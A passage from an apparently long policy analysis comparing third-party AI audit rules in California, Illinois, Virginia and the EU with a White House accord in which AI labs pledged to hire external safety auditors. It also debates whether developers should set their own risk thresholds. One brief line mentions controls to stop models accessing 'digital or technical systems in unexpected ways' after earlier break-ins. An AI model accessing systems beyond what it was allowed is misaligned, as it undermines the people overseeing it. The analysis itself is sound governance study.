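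A recognised auditor can charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. It must be free of the company's control, and it can lose its status for hiding conflicts of interest, keeping poor records or allowing security lapses. It reports each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding. The law doesn't require it to publish its findings about any developer.

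A developer might still hire such an auditor to strengthen its position in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows the recognised standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This gives companies some reward for being careful, but a plaintiff might find an unfavourable audit just as useful.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have created a state commission to publish minimum compliance standards and advanced safety standards for systems that substantially exceed the minimum. The enacted law has neither the commission nor the standards. A state body could have used the advanced standards to judge whether a company's thresholds made sense, whereas the agency's main task now is to decide who is competent to audit.

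The companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer a case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules because they already have a regulator.

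Earlier drafts of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The legislature weakened this protection, and the enacted law forbids them to seek or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore write a lenient report and start working for the developer days after the audit ends, unless the state's rules on other conflicts of interest prevent it.

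The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the register as premature. Its representative, Laura Bennett, warned that a register without clear standards "will breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The legislature partly addressed this concern by scheduling the criteria for recognised auditors a year before the register. But registering is separate from earning recognition, and customers might well mistake a registration number for a sign of quality.

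Illinois developers must start hiring auditors on the same day that California's criteria are due, so the first compulsory audits will probably begin before anyone has had time to apply those criteria, and a year before the register has to open.

Virginia has so far only ordered a study. Its House Bill 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend legislation for licensing AI auditors. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. The Coalition is an advocacy group that contributed to the Illinois bill and testified for the Californian ones. It compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which have to protect their reputations, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's false accounts. But Andersen had a reputation to protect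 and approved the accounts anyway. Investors found out when Enron failed, and if a bad audit of an AI developer came to light the same way, the failure could be a catastrophe.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

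The code deals with risk tolerance more directly than the American state laws do. For each systemic risk, a signatory must describe and justify how it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It normally does this by defining measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier its model has not yet reached. It must allow a safety margin, and may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

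Companies still write these criteria themselves, and the code sets no maximum probability of disaster. But they must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, whose staff can question a weak justification. The European Commission can also demand documents, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

Signatories must also have independent outsiders test their models, with two main exceptions. A company is exempt if its model is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the process, or if the company has searched properly and can't find qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so companies could use the second exception often.

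In Europe, outside evaluators test models, and officials can review the criteria for acceptable risk. Outside auditors in Illinois check compliance, but the act doesn't explicitly assign anyone to review the criteria. European fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which is $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, while the Illinois maximum for a first violation is $1 million. The AI Office will still need enough expert staff to judge whether a justification is sound or just well written.

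### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump on what Duball identifies as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its four points cover internal controls, staff with enough power to enforce them, independent audits, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which can take action against companies that mislead consumers.

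The companies set dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The list in Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, includes these commitments:

| Date | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
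| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The auditors will thus be in place up to a month before the standards they would presumably use. The companies will write those standards themselves. No date has been set for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still have no findings a year later.

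The auditor's task is also vague. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agree to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which might mean testing models, reviewing records or watching the company continuously. The statement describes controls to stop models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". These controls are a sensible response to the summer's break-ins, but they wouldn't stop a model from explaining how to make a pathogen.

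Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start", and it could be a useful one. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had announced much less outside evaluation than Anthropic and OpenAI, so even a vague contract might let someone new see inside them. Each company could make its promise much easier to judge if, in January, it published the auditor's name, scope, access and delivery date.

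### The argument over self-written standards

Suppose two companies in Illinois have equally capable models, which would help a science graduate make a known biological weapon but couldn't replace a leading virologist. The first company's framework requires safeguards once a model can give a graduate that help. The company installs them a week late, and the auditor reports a deviation. The second company's framework requires safeguards only once a model can fully replace a leading virologist, so the company adds none and the auditor reports no deviation. Only the first company risks a fine, even though its model is safer.

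The act requires developers to describe how they define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. An assertive auditor might argue that a threshold set too high to identify such capabilities doesn't meet that requirement. The company would answer that it only has to describe its approach, which it has done. The wording favours the company, although an attorney general could try to persuade a court otherwise.

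The state laws settle some value assumptions for developers. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident, a much lower cut-off than the thousands in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Illinois act also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, a broad category that includes the models behind chatbots. A developer can therefore discount dangerous information that anyone could find in a library, but it can't argue that its model adds little marginal risk when the information is otherwise available only from a rival's model. A catastrophic risk must also be "foreseeable and material", however, and the act doesn't specify the probability at which a risk becomes material.

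*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, makes the best argument for leaving thresholds to developers. Because AI changes quickly, governments that act early may lock bad rules into law, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management, since they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better rules. The report presents SB 53 as a first step and recommends that the state build its capacity for evaluation.

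One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another works at the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These ties don't refute its argument, which recent experience supports. Anthropic changed its framework five times in 2026, much faster than most legislatures could amend a statute. If a 2024 law had defined dangerous biological ability by a score on a written test, it could have restricted models that later gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory.

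A legal limit on the probability of disaster wouldn't be easy to apply either, because forecasters' estimates of biological risk vary widely. Somebody would have to set the limit and review each company's estimates.

But flexible laws also affect what companies are willing to promise. California and Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so every precise promise is a legal risk. A company that promises tests every three months breaks its framework if it is three days late, as Anthropic once was. Company lawyers will notice that promising tests "as appropriate" carries almost no risk of being late. If they replace firm commitments with vague ones, companies will appear more compliant and auditors will have less to check.

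Publishing frameworks counteracts this to some extent, because rivals, journalists and people who compile scorecards can compare them. Illinois also requires companies to justify material changes. But public scrutiny only works if people notice and care, and Google DeepMind and xAI have both made their published thresholds vaguer with few apparent consequences.

Other critics doubt that companies' promises are the right starting point. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. One advantage of liability is that a court can consider the harm itself without accepting the company's threshold. Duball also reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and such a case could bring internal records into evidence. But lawsuits mostly come after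 the damage, and no company could cover the losses from a pandemic.

A legislature could keep much of the flexibility and still have auditors examine the thresholds. It could require each developer to state the highest probability of a legally defined catastrophe it is willing to accept, and to explain how its thresholds keep the risk below that figure. The auditor would report whether the explanation is sound. A lax company could still choose a high figure, but it would have to defend that figure in public, and officials could set a limit later, once they had several companies' figures to compare. The estimates would be rough, and companies would complain, with some justification, that rivals and journalists would misuse them.

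Illinois will have regular opportunities to make such a change. Its emergency management agency must publish its first report, including any recommended updates to the act, by 1 January 2029. By then the agency may have the redacted results of one round of audits.
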